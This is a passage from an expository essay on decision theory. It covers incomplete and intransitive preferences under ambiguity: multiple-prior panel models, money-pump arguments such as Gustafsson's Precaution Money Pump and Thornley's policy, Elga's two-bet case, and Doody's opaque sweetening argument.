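for every act f and all constant acts x and y, if x ≽ f and f ≽ y, then x ≽ y.

Constant-bound transitivity rests on the idea that an agent knows what sure sums are worth to her, so she can use them to estimate the value of anything else. If a sure sum x is at least as good as an option f, then x is an upper limit on the value of f. If f is at least as good as a sure sum y, then y is a lower limit. The axiom requires that the lower limit is never above the upper one. Any preferences that a utility function can represent satisfy it.

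The agent with panels at 0.3–0.5 and 0.6–0.8 violates the condition, because for her a sure 50 is at least as good as the bet and the bet is at least as good as a sure 60. Nakamura and Yanagita give the example of a person who finds an act no better than a sure $100 but at least as good as a sure $200, which they call "ill-behaved". That description is fair if a weak preference is a judgement of what the act is worth, since nothing can be worth at most 100 and at least 200, but less fair if "f ≽ g" means only that the person may choose f over g, as it does for the behavioural preferences of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues.

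The limits also show why completeness and constant-bound transitivity pull in opposite directions. Call the highest sure utility that f is at least as good as its floor, and the lowest sure utility that is at least as good as f its ceiling. In the panel model they are:

floor(f) = max over panels P of min over p in P of E_p(f)

ceiling(f) = min over panels P of max over p in P of E_p(f)

If an act f has its floor below its ceiling, f is unranked against every sure sum strictly between them, so completeness fails. If the floor is above the ceiling, constant-bound transitivity fails. Together, the two axioms therefore require every act's floor to equal its ceiling.

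Because of independence, it is enough to consider comparisons with sure sums. To compare f with g, one can find a third act h that cancels out the ambiguity in g, so that a half-and-half mixture of g and h has the same value in every state. Then f is preferred to g exactly when a half-and-half mixture of f and h is preferred to that sure value.

### Either comparison, both, or their average

Nakamura and Yanagita's main theorems describe the same trade-off using two ways of comparing acts. The advantage of act f over act g under the prior p is D_p = E_p(f) − E_p(g).

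- One-panel test: at least one panel unanimously supports f, so max_P min_{p∈P} D_p ≥ 0.
- Every-panel test: every panel has at least one member who supports f, so min_P max_{p∈P} D_p ≥ 0.

The general model uses only the one-panel test. The every-panel test reverses the order of "some" and "every", so f passes it exactly when no panel unanimously ranks g strictly above f.

The theorem on completeness is that generalized Bewley preferences are complete exactly when some utility function and some collection of panels represent them by the rule that either test is enough:

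f ≽ g if and only if max{max_P min_{p∈P} D_p, min_P max_{p∈P} D_p} ≥ 0.

This rule can't leave f and g unranked. If f fails the one-panel test against g, every panel has a member who thinks g is strictly better, so g passes the every-panel test against f.

The theorem on constant-bound transitivity has the same form, but f must now pass both tests:

f ≽ g if and only if min{max_P min_{p∈P} D_p, min_P max_{p∈P} D_p} ≥ 0.

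Under this rule, a sure x is at least as good as f only if x is at least as high as both the floor and the ceiling, and f is at least as good as a sure y only if y is no higher than either. So when both rankings hold, x can't be lower than y.

Preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when one can represent them by averaging the two numbers:

f ≽ g if and only if ½ max_P min_{p∈P} D_p + ½ min_P max_{p∈P} D_p ≥ 0.

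Reversing a comparison turns each number into the negative of the other, so the average for g over f always equals minus the average for f over g only if the weights are equal. With unequal weights, one of the two axioms may fail.

In the earlier example, where the panels' ranges are 0.3–0.6 and 0.5–0.8, the bet on E has a floor of 50 and a ceiling of 60. If she requires only one of the two tests, the bet ties with every sum from 50 to 60. If she requires both, the bet is unranked against sums strictly between 50 and 60. If she averages, it is worth exactly 55.

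The duality also clarifies the small-improvement test, whose pattern could come from either a gap or a tie that survives small changes. Completeness rules out gaps. Nakamura and Yanagita prove that, in their model, constant-bound transitivity is equivalent to ruling out ties that survive every small enough change to the two acts. So an agent who satisfies constant-bound transitivity and still shows the pattern after every small enough change must have a gap.

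They also show that completeness is equivalent to a kind of transitivity, given reflexivity, unambiguous transitivity and independence. The condition is that, for constant acts x and y, if x is not at least as good as f, and f is not at least as good as y, then x is not at least as good as y. If the bet and a sure 55 were unranked, neither would be at least as good as the other, so the condition would imply that 55 is not at least as good as itself, contradicting reflexivity.

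### What the panels must have in common

Constant-bound transitivity holds exactly when every two panels share at least one prior. If one panel supports x over f, another supports f over y, and both contain the prior p, then x is worth at least E_p(f), which is at least as much as y. If two panels share no prior, some act has an expected value above a certain sum under every prior in one panel and below a lower sum under every prior in the other, so transitivity fails.

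Completeness holds exactly when the collection has no "cutting hyperplane", meaning an act and a sure sum for which every panel has a member who values the act above the sum and another who values it below. When one exists, no panel is unanimous in either direction, so the agent can't rank the act and the sum.

When the only two states are E and not-E, each panel is a range of probabilities for E. Constant-bound transitivity requires that every two ranges meet, and completeness requires that no probability lies strictly inside all of them. Together, these conditions leave exactly one probability common to all the ranges. In the table, the ranges 0.3–0.55 and 0.55–0.8 meet only at 0.55, and the agent ranks every act by its expected utility under that probability. Nakamura and Yanagita prove that, with two states, all generalized Bewley preferences that satisfy both axioms are subjective expected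 utility preferences. So for bets on a single event, an agent with such preferences who satisfies completeness and constant-bound transitivity must also satisfy full transitivity.

With two states, the simpler rules can produce the same preferences as the panels. The agent with ranges 0.3–0.5 and 0.6–0.8 has the same preferences as someone who applies the justifiability rule to the single range 0.5–0.6, and the agent with ranges 0.3–0.6 and 0.5–0.8 has the same preferences as someone who applies the unanimity rule to that range. An economist who inferred a single set of priors from the first agent's preferences would attribute to her probabilities such as 0.55, which is in neither of her panels.

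This is a reason to be careful with Nakamura and Yanagita's claim that the axioms correspond to "cognitive processes". The theorems establish that an agent who satisfies an axiom has preferences *as if* she had followed a certain procedure, but other procedures can lead to the same preferences, as the two-state case shows. Even if she did follow the procedure, that wouldn't justify it. To defend her, someone has to explain why she divided her priors into these panels and why the agreement of a single panel is enough. This might be easy for a company with several departments, but it is harder for one person with one body of evidence, because the evidence may support a range of probabilities without sorting them into groups.

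### Three forecasters and a strict cycle

With three or more states, an agent can satisfy completeness and constant-bound transitivity without maximising expected utility. Suppose an urn contains red, black and yellow balls in unknown proportions, and she consults three forecasters. Each gives a different colour a probability of 0.6 and the other two colours 0.2 each. Her panels are the three pairs of forecasters, so she follows majority rule and weakly prefers f to g if at least two of the three forecasters support f.

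Any two pairs share a forecaster, so constant-bound transitivity holds. Completeness also holds, because for any two acts, at least two forecasters support the same one. Consider three bets with the same payoffs as the die bets in the previous section.

| Bet | Payoffs on red, black, yellow | Value if red is likeliest | Value if black is likeliest | Value if yellow is likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
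| X | 30, 10, 20 | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| Y | 20, 30, 10 | 20 | 24 | 16 |
| Z | 10, 20, 30 | 16 | 20 | 24 |

Two forecasters prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The agent therefore has a strict cycle, X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X, even though she satisfies both axioms. She is also indifferent between each bet and a sure 20. Constant-bound transitivity doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to chains with sure sums at both ends and an act in the middle. Here the sure 20 is in the middle, so the axiom doesn't imply X ≽ Z from X ≽ 20 and 20 ≽ Z.

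The cycle remains even with a payment of 1, so the Upfront Money Pump works on her. An agent who follows the justifiability rule is safe from that pump, although she violates constant-bound transitivity. If the reason to be transitive is to avoid paying for what one could have kept for free, constant-bound transitivity is the wrong part of the axiom to keep. The best argument for it must be Nakamura and Yanagita's, that an act shouldn't have a lower limit above its upper limit.

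### Which preferences avoid strict cycles

*Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, working paper 2015, published 2019) gives the condition that excludes strict cycles in a parallel theory of risk. In this theory, all probabilities are known, and the agent has several utility functions instead of several priors. The utility functions are grouped into sets called coalitions. The agent weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q if every coalition contains at least one utility function under which p has at least as high an expected utility as q.

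Hara and colleagues prove that any reflexive preferences that satisfy independence have this form, even if they are incomplete, intransitive and discontinuous. The other axioms then restrict the coalitions. If preferences are continuous and the set of prizes is compact (any finite set of prizes is), one can choose the coalitions as follows:

| Further axioms | Coalitions |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Every two share a member |
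| Completeness and no strict cycles | All share a member |
| Completeness and transitive strict preference | There is only one |
| Transitivity | Each has only one member |
| Completeness and transitivity | There is only one, with one member |

For Hara and colleagues, overlap between every two coalitions yields completeness, whereas for Nakamura and Yanagita, overlap between every two panels yields constant-bound transitivity. The results differ because a panel can establish a weak preference, while a coalition can block one. Without a member in common, two panels can establish limits that cross, and two coalitions can block p in favour of q and q in favour of p, leaving p and q unranked.

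When preferences are complete, strict cycles cannot occur if one utility function belongs to every coalition. The decision maker strictly prefers p to q only if all the utility functions in some coalition rank p higher. The shared function is in that coalition, so its value would have to rise at every step of a strict cycle and still return to where it started, which is impossible.

The same reasoning applies to the three forecasters. Suppose that only two of the pairs can block a choice, and that the forecaster who thinks red is likeliest belongs to both. The agent still strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, because this forecaster and one of the others agree each time. But the two forecasters who prefer Z to X can no longer block a choice, so X and Z tie. This removes the cycle, although the agent's strict preferences still aren't transitive. However, one forecaster now has a veto over every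 strict preference, and an agent whose evidence supports all three equally would have no reason to choose which one.

Much of ordinary economics still holds when preferences have no strict cycles. Hara and colleagues show that if an agent's preferences are also complete and continuous and satisfy independence, she has a best lottery among all lotteries over a finite set of prizes, and at least one sure prize is among the best. Games between such agents have a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning that the players can randomise so that none of them has a better response to the others.

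Other standard results fail. An agent may strictly prefer one lottery to another but set a lower selling price for it than for the other. This pattern is known as preference reversal, and experimenters who infer preferences from selling prices would get her ranking wrong. A risk-averse agent will want to diversify between two assets but not necessarily among three or more, even if her strict preferences are transitive.

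### When forecasts disagree about future information

So far the priors have disagreed about what is true, but people can also disagree about what they will learn. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Preferences with Multiple Forecasts*, consider a decision maker who picks a menu of acts for the members of a group. Each member then receives some information, updates her beliefs and chooses an act from the menu. A forecast π specifies how likely a member is to end up with each possible belief p. The value of a menu F under that forecast is

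Σ π(p) · max_{f∈F} E_p(f),

where the sum runs over the possible beliefs.

In their example, a government offers employment programmes to Alice and Bob, who agree about the likely demand for skills. Alice expects to have detailed information about demand when she chooses a job, but Bob doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that one programme offers two specialised jobs, each worth 100 if demand favours it and 0 otherwise, and each kind of demand has probability one half. The other programme offers a secure job worth 60. The specialised programme is worth 100 to Alice if she expects to know the demand before she chooses, and 50 to Bob if he expects to learn nothing. A government that requires unanimity can't rank the programmes, even though Alice and Bob have the same prior.

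Nakamura and Yanagita also derive three rules for menus: the unanimity rule, the justifiability rule and the general rule with several panels. An ordinary act is a menu with one item, so it leaves nothing to choose later. Information therefore doesn't affect its value, and only disagreement about the states remains.

### Restoring both axioms

A government or a company usually has to act on a ranking that is complete and transitive. Nakamura and Yanagita therefore ask which rankings of this kind fit the decision maker's original preferences. They assume that the new ranking is continuous and impose two conditions:

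- It ranks sure outcomes as the original preferences do.
- If some sure outcome x separates two menus, so that the original preferences put F strictly above x and x strictly above G, and small changes wouldn't affect either comparison, then the new ranking puts F strictly above G.

These conditions hold exactly when the new ranking gives every menu a value between its floor and its ceiling:

U(F) = α(F) · floor(F) + (1 − α(F)) · ceiling(F),

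where the weight α(F) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from menu to menu. For the panels with ranges 0.3–0.5 and 0.6–0.8, the bet on E gets a value from 50 to 60, and the same is true for the panels with ranges 0.3–0.6 and 0.5–0.8. The procedure thus treats ties and gaps alike. In the urn with three forecasters, X, Y and Z each have a floor and a ceiling of 20. Every choice of weights makes them equal, and all three strict preferences in the cycle disappear.

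The freedom to choose weights is also a weakness. If a single panel has priors from 0.3 to 0.7 and both payoffs of the bet on E rise by 1, every prior favours the improved bet. But the improved bet's value may be anywhere from 31 to 71, and the original's anywhere from 30 to 70. No sure sum separates these ranges, so the conditions allow a ranking that puts the original bet first. A sensible procedure would need a further condition to preserve unanimous judgements.

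Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility and Weak Uncertainty Aversion*, remove this freedom by always taking the lower of the two values:

U(f) = min{floor(f), ceiling(f)}.

The bet on E is then worth 50, 50 and 55 for the three pairs of panels in the first table. With a single panel, this is the maxmin rule. The resulting preferences are complete and transitive, and under them the improved bet is worth 31 and the original 30. But they satisfy independence only for mixtures with constant acts. Full independence is replaced by a mild form of ambiguity aversion, which says that if the agent is indifferent between two acts and mixing them removes all the ambiguity, she likes the mixture at least as much as either act. With priors from 0.3 to 0.7, for example, she values the bet on E and the opposite bet at 30 each, but a half-and-half mixture of the two at 50. Independence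 would require her to be indifferent between the mixture and either bet.

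## Can an agent with unranked options be exploited?

The Upfront Money Pump works on strict cycles, which neither the unanimity rule nor the justifiability rule produces. But an agent who follows either rule can lose money through her own choices. Suppose she holds a sure 60, and a dealer tells her in advance that she may swap it for the bet on E and then swap the bet for a sure 40. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with 40 when she could have kept 60.

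Neither swap goes against her preferences, because the bet is unranked against both sums under the unanimity rule and ties with both under the justifiability rule. The first swap is favorable under priors above 0.6, and the second under priors below 0.4. No prior makes both swaps favorable, so an agent with only one prior would refuse at least one of them.

Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, uses such losses to tell indifference from incompleteness. He defines both in terms of strict preferences, so that a series of swaps between indifferent options never leaves the agent worse off, but swaps between options she can't rank may. An observer can't tell from a single choice whether she is indifferent or unable to rank the options. By this standard, if an agent who follows the justifiability rule treats the bet as tied with each of the two sums,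 those ties count as incompleteness rather than indifference.

### A loss she can avoid

*Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a general version of this pump, which Gustafsson calls the Single-Souring Money Pump and traces back to Ruth Chang. He classes it as non-forcing because the agent's preferences allow each step without requiring it. She can refuse the first offer, or accept it and then keep the bet. The pump is a poor scheme for the dealer, since he may only exchange a bet for 60, which needn't benefit him. But the agent might still lose 20 without ever acting against a preference.

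Gustafsson thinks that her mistake would be to accept the first offer. His argument has four steps:

1. It is irrational to give up 60 and end up with 40, since she knew about both offers.
2. If her beliefs and preferences are rational but a series of her choices isn't, at least one of those choices is irrational.
3. The second swap isn't irrational, because the 60 is gone by then and she doesn't prefer the bet to 40. So if she makes both swaps, the first one is the mistake.
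4. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will in fact do later. The first swap is therefore a mistake even if she would have kept the bet.

Under the resulting rule of caution, an agent doesn't take a step that could leave her with something worse than the alternative and couldn't leave her with anything better. She therefore keeps the 60, because accepting the first offer could leave her with 40, which is worse, or with the bet, which isn't better.

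This caution means she may take the bet if the dealer offers nothing else, but must turn it down once he adds the second offer, even though she could refuse the 40. She might object that she always keeps what she has when she can't rank two options, so she is certain that she would keep the bet. Gustafsson replies that none of his four steps depends on what she expects to do. Her habit would matter if breaking it were irrational, but then what she could rationally choose between the bet and 40 would depend on how she came to face that choice. That conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, the assumption that what she can rationally choose depends only on the options still open to her.

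Caution can't prevent every loss. Suppose she has to pick one of two menus. The first contains a sure 50 and the bet on E with each payoff reduced by 1, and the second contains the full bet and a sure 49. Whichever menu she picks, her preferences allow her to take the reduced option even though the other menu contained the full version, but again, nothing forces her to.

### A pump that exploits caution

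Gustafsson designed the Precaution Money Pump to force the payment. The agent now holds the bet on E. The dealer makes up to four offers, all of which she knows in advance, and leaves as soon as she accepts one. If she refuses them all, she keeps the bet for free. "The bet less 1" pays 1 less than the bet whether or not E occurs.

| Offer | If she accepts | Where refusing could lead | What she does |
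|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bet less 1 | The bet less 2, or 50 | Accepts |
| 2 | The bet less 2 | 50 | Either |
| 3 | 50 | The bet, or 49 | Accepts |
| 4 | 49 | The bet | Either |

She reasons from the bottom row up. At offer 4 she can't rank the bet against 49, so she might take either. If she refuses offer 3, she could end up with 49, which is worse than the 50 she gets by accepting, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to 50. Being cautious, she accepts. Offer 2 is then a choice between the bet less 2 and 50, which she also can't rank. If she refuses offer 1, she could end up with the bet less 2, which is worse than the bet less 1 she gets by accepting, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the bet less 1. So she accepts offer 1 and pays 1 for a bet she already had.

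The same reasoning applies if she follows the justifiability rule. It requires only that she has no preference between the options, which is true of both ties and gaps.

The payment needn't be small. Suppose the first two offers are the bet less 18 and the bet less 19. The bet less 19 is still worth 51 under her highest prior, so she doesn't prefer 50 to it, and if she chooses cautiously, she pays 18. A wider range of priors would let the dealer charge even more. Gustafsson also describes a ruinous version for preferences that persist under small changes in money, in which the agent pays a large sum at the start to avoid a long series of such pumps.

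She pays here because she looks ahead and fears what she might do later. If she compared each offer only with the bet in her hand, she would refuse the first two, because the bet is better than the same bet minus 1 or 2.

### What the argument needs

Gustafsson lists ten assumptions, which come to this:

- A gap survives some small souring, and if it survives a souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other.
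- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free. Preferences that would force an otherwise rational agent to do this are irrational, and the dealer's offers are possible.
- The agent uses backward induction, at least at points that she can reach without an irrational choice.
- The first, second and fourth steps of the argument for caution are correct.
- Decision-Tree Separability, which supports the third step, is correct.

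The bet on E is unranked against both 50 and 49, so the gap survives sourings. The money pump against strict cycles also relies on the assumptions about paying for nothing and about backward induction, so someone who accepts that pump has little reason to reject them here. The remaining step to question is the argument for caution.

Wlodek Rabinowicz has challenged its second step. He imagines an agent who is undecided between two rankings. In the running example, the prior of 0.7 ranks the bet above 60 and 60 above 40, while the prior of 0.3 ranks 60 above 40 and 40 above the bet. Swapping 60 for the bet is an improvement on the first ranking, and swapping the bet for 40 is an improvement on the second, but making both swaps leaves her worse off on either ranking. On this view, only the combination of swaps is a mistake.

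Gustafsson replies that the agent makes one choice at a time. If no single choice is irrational, the irrationality of the combination can't stop her from completing it at any point. And if it does stop her at the last choice, then taking the 40 is irrational, as the second step says. This is a good reply, but it makes the third step harder to defend, because the only thing wrong with taking the 40 is that she gave up 60 earlier. So the case for caution depends mainly on Decision-Tree Separability.

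The assumption is also less compelling here than in the money pump against cyclic preferences, because an agent who refuses to trade the bet for 40 is not turning down something she prefers to the bet.

### Ties that survive sourings

Gustafsson's separate argument for transitivity assumes that any souring breaks indifference, so it doesn't apply to the ties of an agent who follows the justifiability rule. He relies on the Precaution Money Pump for those ties. This is consistent with how he distinguishes gaps from indifference. He is willing to treat a gap that any souring would break as if it were indifference, so he should also be willing to treat a tie that survives sourings as a gap.

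But the argument against these ties then needs all the assumptions behind caution, unlike the argument against strict cycles. Anyone who rejects caution has only the argument from dominance, which an agent who follows the justifiability rule must reject anyway.

### Remembering what she turned down

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that agents with incomplete preferences follow a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, an agent who has given up 60 for the bet will refuse to swap the bet for 40. She doesn't prefer 40 to the bet, so she can follow the policy without acting against her preferences.

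The policy also changes the Precaution Money Pump. At offer 4 she won't take 49, because she has turned down 50. At offer 2 she won't take the bet less 2, because she has turned down the bet less 1. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to 50 or to the full bet. The full bet is better than the bet less 1, and 50 isn't worse than it, so being cautious now means refusing to pay.

Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against a strict preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she foresees the offers. Suppose she turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y only if Y is worse than X. If she also preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity Z would be worse than X too, and with foresight she would never have turned down X for a choice between two worse options. Strict preference is transitive under both the unanimity rule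 and the justifiability rule, so she can follow the policy under either.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops a similar idea into a general rule of choice. Thornley and Petersen both write about artificial agents, so they ask whether incomplete preferences must lead to losses rather than whether a rational person may have them.

Petersen builds on Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley argues that rational preferences need be neither complete nor transitive as long as they are Suzumura consistent: if every option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last must not be strictly better than the first. Under Strong Maximality, his proposed rule for choosing from a menu, the agent eliminates every option that is strictly worse than another, then every option that is as good as an eliminated one, and so on.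 Petersen applies this rule to plans and adds a tie-breaker. If several plans are still acceptable, the agent avoids any that was worse than another plan available to her earlier.

An agent who knows all the offers and follows this rule never ends up with something worse than she could have had, whether she picks an acceptable plan afresh at each point or uses backward induction. Petersen also shows that backward induction needs the tie-breaker, because Strong Maximality alone doesn't guarantee this result. The proofs for cases with uncertain events assume one probability and several utility functions, so they cover gaps that come from tastes. But in the pumps above, the agent learns nothing about E between offers, so she can treat the bet as a fixed item, like a sum of money.

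These results favour the unanimity rule, whose preferences are transitive and therefore Suzumura consistent. Preferences under the justifiability rule violate Suzumura consistency, because the bet ties with both 40 and 60. If the agent applies Strong Maximality to a menu of 60, 40 and the bet, she first eliminates 40, then the bet because it ties with 40, and then 60 because it ties with the bet, which leaves her nothing to choose. She can avoid this by treating her ties as gaps, so that she eliminates only 40, but then she gives up completeness, which was the rule's main attraction.

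### Intransitive choices without a loss

In *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005), Mandler shows that an agent can choose intransitively without harm if her preferences are transitive but incomplete. Someone who takes 40 over the bet on Monday, the bet over 60 on Tuesday and 60 over 40 on Wednesday may prefer 60 to 40 and have no preference between the bet and either amount. She loses money only if she gives up 60 for the bet and then gives up the same bet for 40, and a policy like Thornley's prevents that.

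Ranking every option carelessly can be worse than leaving some unranked. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, imagine someone who ranks options by fairness and turns to efficiency only when she can't compare them for fairness. Option a is fairer than c, but neither can be compared with b for fairness. Since c is more efficient than b, and b is more efficient than a, her completed preferences are a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ a. This cycle, which was absent from her ranking by fairness alone, exposes her to the Upfront Money Pump.

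### Whether past options should count

Thornley's policy makes a choice depend on options that are no longer available. Gustafsson grants that a similar requirement, to stick to one's plan unless one prefers not to, would block the Precaution Money Pump, but he doesn't see why rationality should impose it. At offer 4, the agent's only reason to rule out 49 is that she could have had 50. The 50 is now gone, so turning down 49 because of it would be caring about a sunk cost.

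People who let sunk costs guide them are usually criticized for acting against what they now prefer. Someone who sits through a dull film because she paid for the ticket would rather be elsewhere. The agent at offer 4 has no preference that her memory could override, and she has to choose somehow. She could toss a coin, but following her record of past refusals works just as well and also protects her from losses. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, argues that a rational analysis of incomplete preferences helps explain the sunk cost effect and people's tendency to stay with the status quo.

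Gustafsson can still say that the policy is only permissible. If taking 49 is also permissible, she might still rationally end up with 49, so his rule of caution still requires her to pay at offer 1. But this seems to count against the rule, because an agent who knows she will stick to the policy would be paying to protect herself from a choice she won't make.

The proof covers only offers that she foresees. Suppose she turns down 60 for the bet, loses, and then unexpectedly has to choose between 20 and 10. Both are worse than the 60 she turned down, so the policy, read literally, forbids both, even though she should take the 20. A workable version has to apply within a sequence of offers she knows about and lapse when something unforeseen happens.

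### Do the gaps close over time?

An agent who follows the policy may gradually come to act as if her preferences were complete. At first, she does not rank the bet against any sum strictly between 30 and 70. Once she has given up 60 for the bet, she will refuse to sell it for less than 60, so the sums she might either accept or refuse now run only from 60 to 70. If she then turns down 65 for it, the range narrows to 65 to 70.

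Petersen replies that this confuses what an agent does with what she was free to do. Suppose a mule can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water and sets off towards the hay. Anyone watching can predict that it will reach the hay, but that doesn't show that it preferred the hay. Both plans were acceptable at the start, and the mule is carrying one out. This argument doesn't cover options that the agent hadn't thought of when she made her plan. For those, Petersen proves limits on how far the gaps in her preferences can close, and some sets of options always remain unranked.

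The reply is convincing as a claim about the judgements of an agent facing ambiguity. She has learned nothing about E by turning down 60, and her priors still run from 0.3 to 0.7. The reply is less convincing about her behaviour within the sequence, because after the first swap she acts as though the bet were worth at least 60.

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences would want to complete them. In their example, two people share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. The agent is in a similar position if her committee has two members, a pessimist with a prior of 0.3 and an optimist with a prior of 0.7, and each can veto a swap. If she holds 40, the pessimist vetoes a swap for the bet, and if she holds the bet, the optimist vetoes a swap for 60. She can therefore remain stuck at 40, even though both members prefer 60 and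 two swaps would get her there.

The two members can do better by making a deal. The pessimist gives up the first veto with one probability, and the optimist gives up the second with another. They choose the probabilities so that the agent ends up with the bet exactly as often as before, but with 60 more often and 40 less often. When both vetoes are gone, her preferences are complete, and she ranks 60 above the bet and the bet above 40.

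Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge two weaknesses in their argument: their agent looks ahead when she makes the deal but judges each later swap in isolation, and the members must agree about which offers are likely to come. The first weakness is serious because an agent who knows that she can swap 40 for the bet and then the bet for 60 can plan to do both without having a preference between the bet and either sum. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to refusing every swap between unranked options than to having unranked options.

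### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga presents a case in which an agent with several priors misses out on free money. Someone offers her two bets, one right after the other, and tells her about both in advance. His example uses probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8, but the range of 0.3 to 0.7 from the bet on E also works.

| What she accepts | If E occurs | If E doesn't occur | Expected value over her priors |
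|---|---|---|---|
| First bet only | −10 | 15 | −2.5 to 7.5 |
| Second bet only | 15 | −10 | −2.5 to 7.5 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taken separately, each bet is better than nothing under some priors and worse under others, so it seems she may refuse either. But if she refuses both, she gets 0 instead of a sure 5. An agent with one prior would never refuse both, because refusing the first bet makes sense only if her prior is at least 0.6, and refusing the second only if it is at most 0.4.

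Isaac Levi accepted that a rational agent might refuse both bets, because he thought she could rely on different probabilities in different decisions. Elga finds this implausible for someone who cares only about money and knows about both offers, though he admits he has no further argument. Gustafsson thinks that an agent can be rational and still forgo a sure gain. His examples involve endless series of ever larger sums, where any choice means giving up a larger sum. The agent here has no such excuse, because she has only four possible results and could easily have picked a better one.

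Elga then asks how the agent could avoid refusing both bets without acting as if she had a single probability. Refusing the first bet could narrow her priors to those that give E a probability of 0.6 or more, so she would accept the second. But her refusal is no evidence about E. By the same logic, someone who puts on a rain poncho when unsure about the weather should become confident that it will rain.

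She could instead plan to accept the second bet if she refuses the first, which is close to Thornley's policy. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. The second bet has the same consequences for her whether she has just refused the first or never heard of it, so rationality can't require her to accept it in one situation but not the other. He raises the same objection to the view that only the pair of refusals is irrational. The objection again relies on Decision-Tree Separability and can be answered in the same way. Sally has no preference about the second bet, so she can base her choice on her earlier refusal.

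Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, criticises how Elga evaluates the first bet, because its value depends on whether the agent will accept the second, which she knows is coming. If she expects to accept the second, for instance, accepting the first guarantees her 5. Chandler also shows that at least one well-known rule for agents with several priors satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, although the most permissive rules still violate it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue against Elga that agents with several priors can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

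Foresight alone doesn't protect an agent who follows the unanimity rule from exploitation. If she expects to refuse the second bet, the first bet and ending up with nothing are unranked, so she may refuse the first bet too. Gustafsson's rule of caution does protect her. Refusing the first bet could leave her with nothing, which is worse than the 5 she could get by accepting it, and no result of accepting is worse than any result of refusing. She therefore accepts the first bet, and can then accept or refuse the second without considering her earlier choice.

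But she can't rely on this rule for Elga's bets and ignore it in the Precaution Money Pump, where it makes her pay. A policy of remembering what she has turned down deals with both cases, but it requires giving up Decision-Tree Separability.

An agent who follows the maxmin rule with foresight also avoids exploitation. If she refused the first bet, she would refuse the second, because its lowest value is −2.5. If she accepted the first, she would accept the second, because that raises her lowest value from −2.5 to 5. At the first offer she therefore compares 5 with 0, and accepts. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument fails against this rule. He adds that the rule has surprising consequences, since it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

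## Can completeness be dropped while transitivity and dominance are kept?

A money pump needs a sequence of offers, and an agent can protect herself by remembering what she has turned down. Other arguments against incomplete preferences need only a single choice between two gambles. They are meant to show that an agent who can't rank some prizes must give up either transitivity or a plausible principle about how her ranking of gambles depends on her ranking of the prizes.

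### Two boxes and twenty dollars

The philosopher Caspar Hare published the best-known puzzle of this kind, opaque sweetening, in 2010. In the version from Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder*, someone can't rank a skiing holiday against a beach holiday, and adding $20 to either one wouldn't change that. A fair coin toss determined which holiday's voucher went into which of two closed boxes. The larger box also contains $20, and she may take one box.

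| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Skiing and $20 | Beach and $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

If she goes by her chances, she should take the larger box, because both boxes give her an even chance of each holiday and the larger one adds $20. But suppose she considers how the coin might have landed. If it landed heads, she is choosing between skiing with $20 and the beach, and if it landed tails, between the beach with $20 and skiing. She has no preference in either case, so she can be certain that she doesn't prefer what is in the larger box, and it seems that she may take either.

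Doody turns the second line of thought into the Never Worse Principle: rationality doesn't require an agent to prefer f to g if there is no state in which she prefers f's prize to g's. Schoenfield defended a similar principle in 2014, arguing that nobody should have to make a choice she knows won't get her anything better.

To see what the principle conflicts with, imagine a third box, which contains skiing on heads and the beach on tails.

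1. The larger box beats the third box by $20 however the coin landed, so by dominance she should prefer it.
2. The third box and the regular box give the same prizes with the same chances, so she should be indifferent between them.
3. By transitivity, she should prefer the larger box to the regular box, which the Never Worse Principle denies.

Someone who likes the Never Worse Principle will probably reject the second step. She knows she can't rank the holiday in the third box against the one in the regular box, so she may see no reason to be indifferent between the boxes.

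### Doody's two buttons

In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) argues that this way out isn't enough, and that any plausible theory that allows incomplete preferences and obeys the Never Worse Principle will violate transitivity. The argument uses two buttons and another fair coin. If the agent presses button A, she wins the skiing holiday on heads, and if she doesn't, she wins it on tails. If she presses button B, she wins the beach holiday on tails, and if she doesn't, she wins it on heads. Each holiday is worth the same to her whether or not she also gets the other.

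| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Press neither | Beach | Skiing |
| Press A only | Both holidays | Nothing |
| Press both | Skiing | Beach |

Compared with pressing neither button, if she presses only A, she gains a skiing holiday on heads and loses one on tails. The gain and loss are equally large and equally likely, so she should be indifferent. If she then presses B as well, she loses a beach holiday on heads and gains one on tails, so she should be indifferent again. Neither step requires her to compare skiing with the beach. By transitivity, she should be indifferent between pressing both buttons and pressing neither. She should therefore prefer pressing both if it also earns her $20, but that is the same choice as the one between the larger box and the regular box.

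So a supporter of the Never Worse Principle who wants to keep transitivity would have to deny that equal chances of gaining and losing the same holiday cancel out, and this denial is very hard to believe. Doody also thinks the money pump for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness, so giving up transitivity is a bad option for someone who wanted to give up only completeness.

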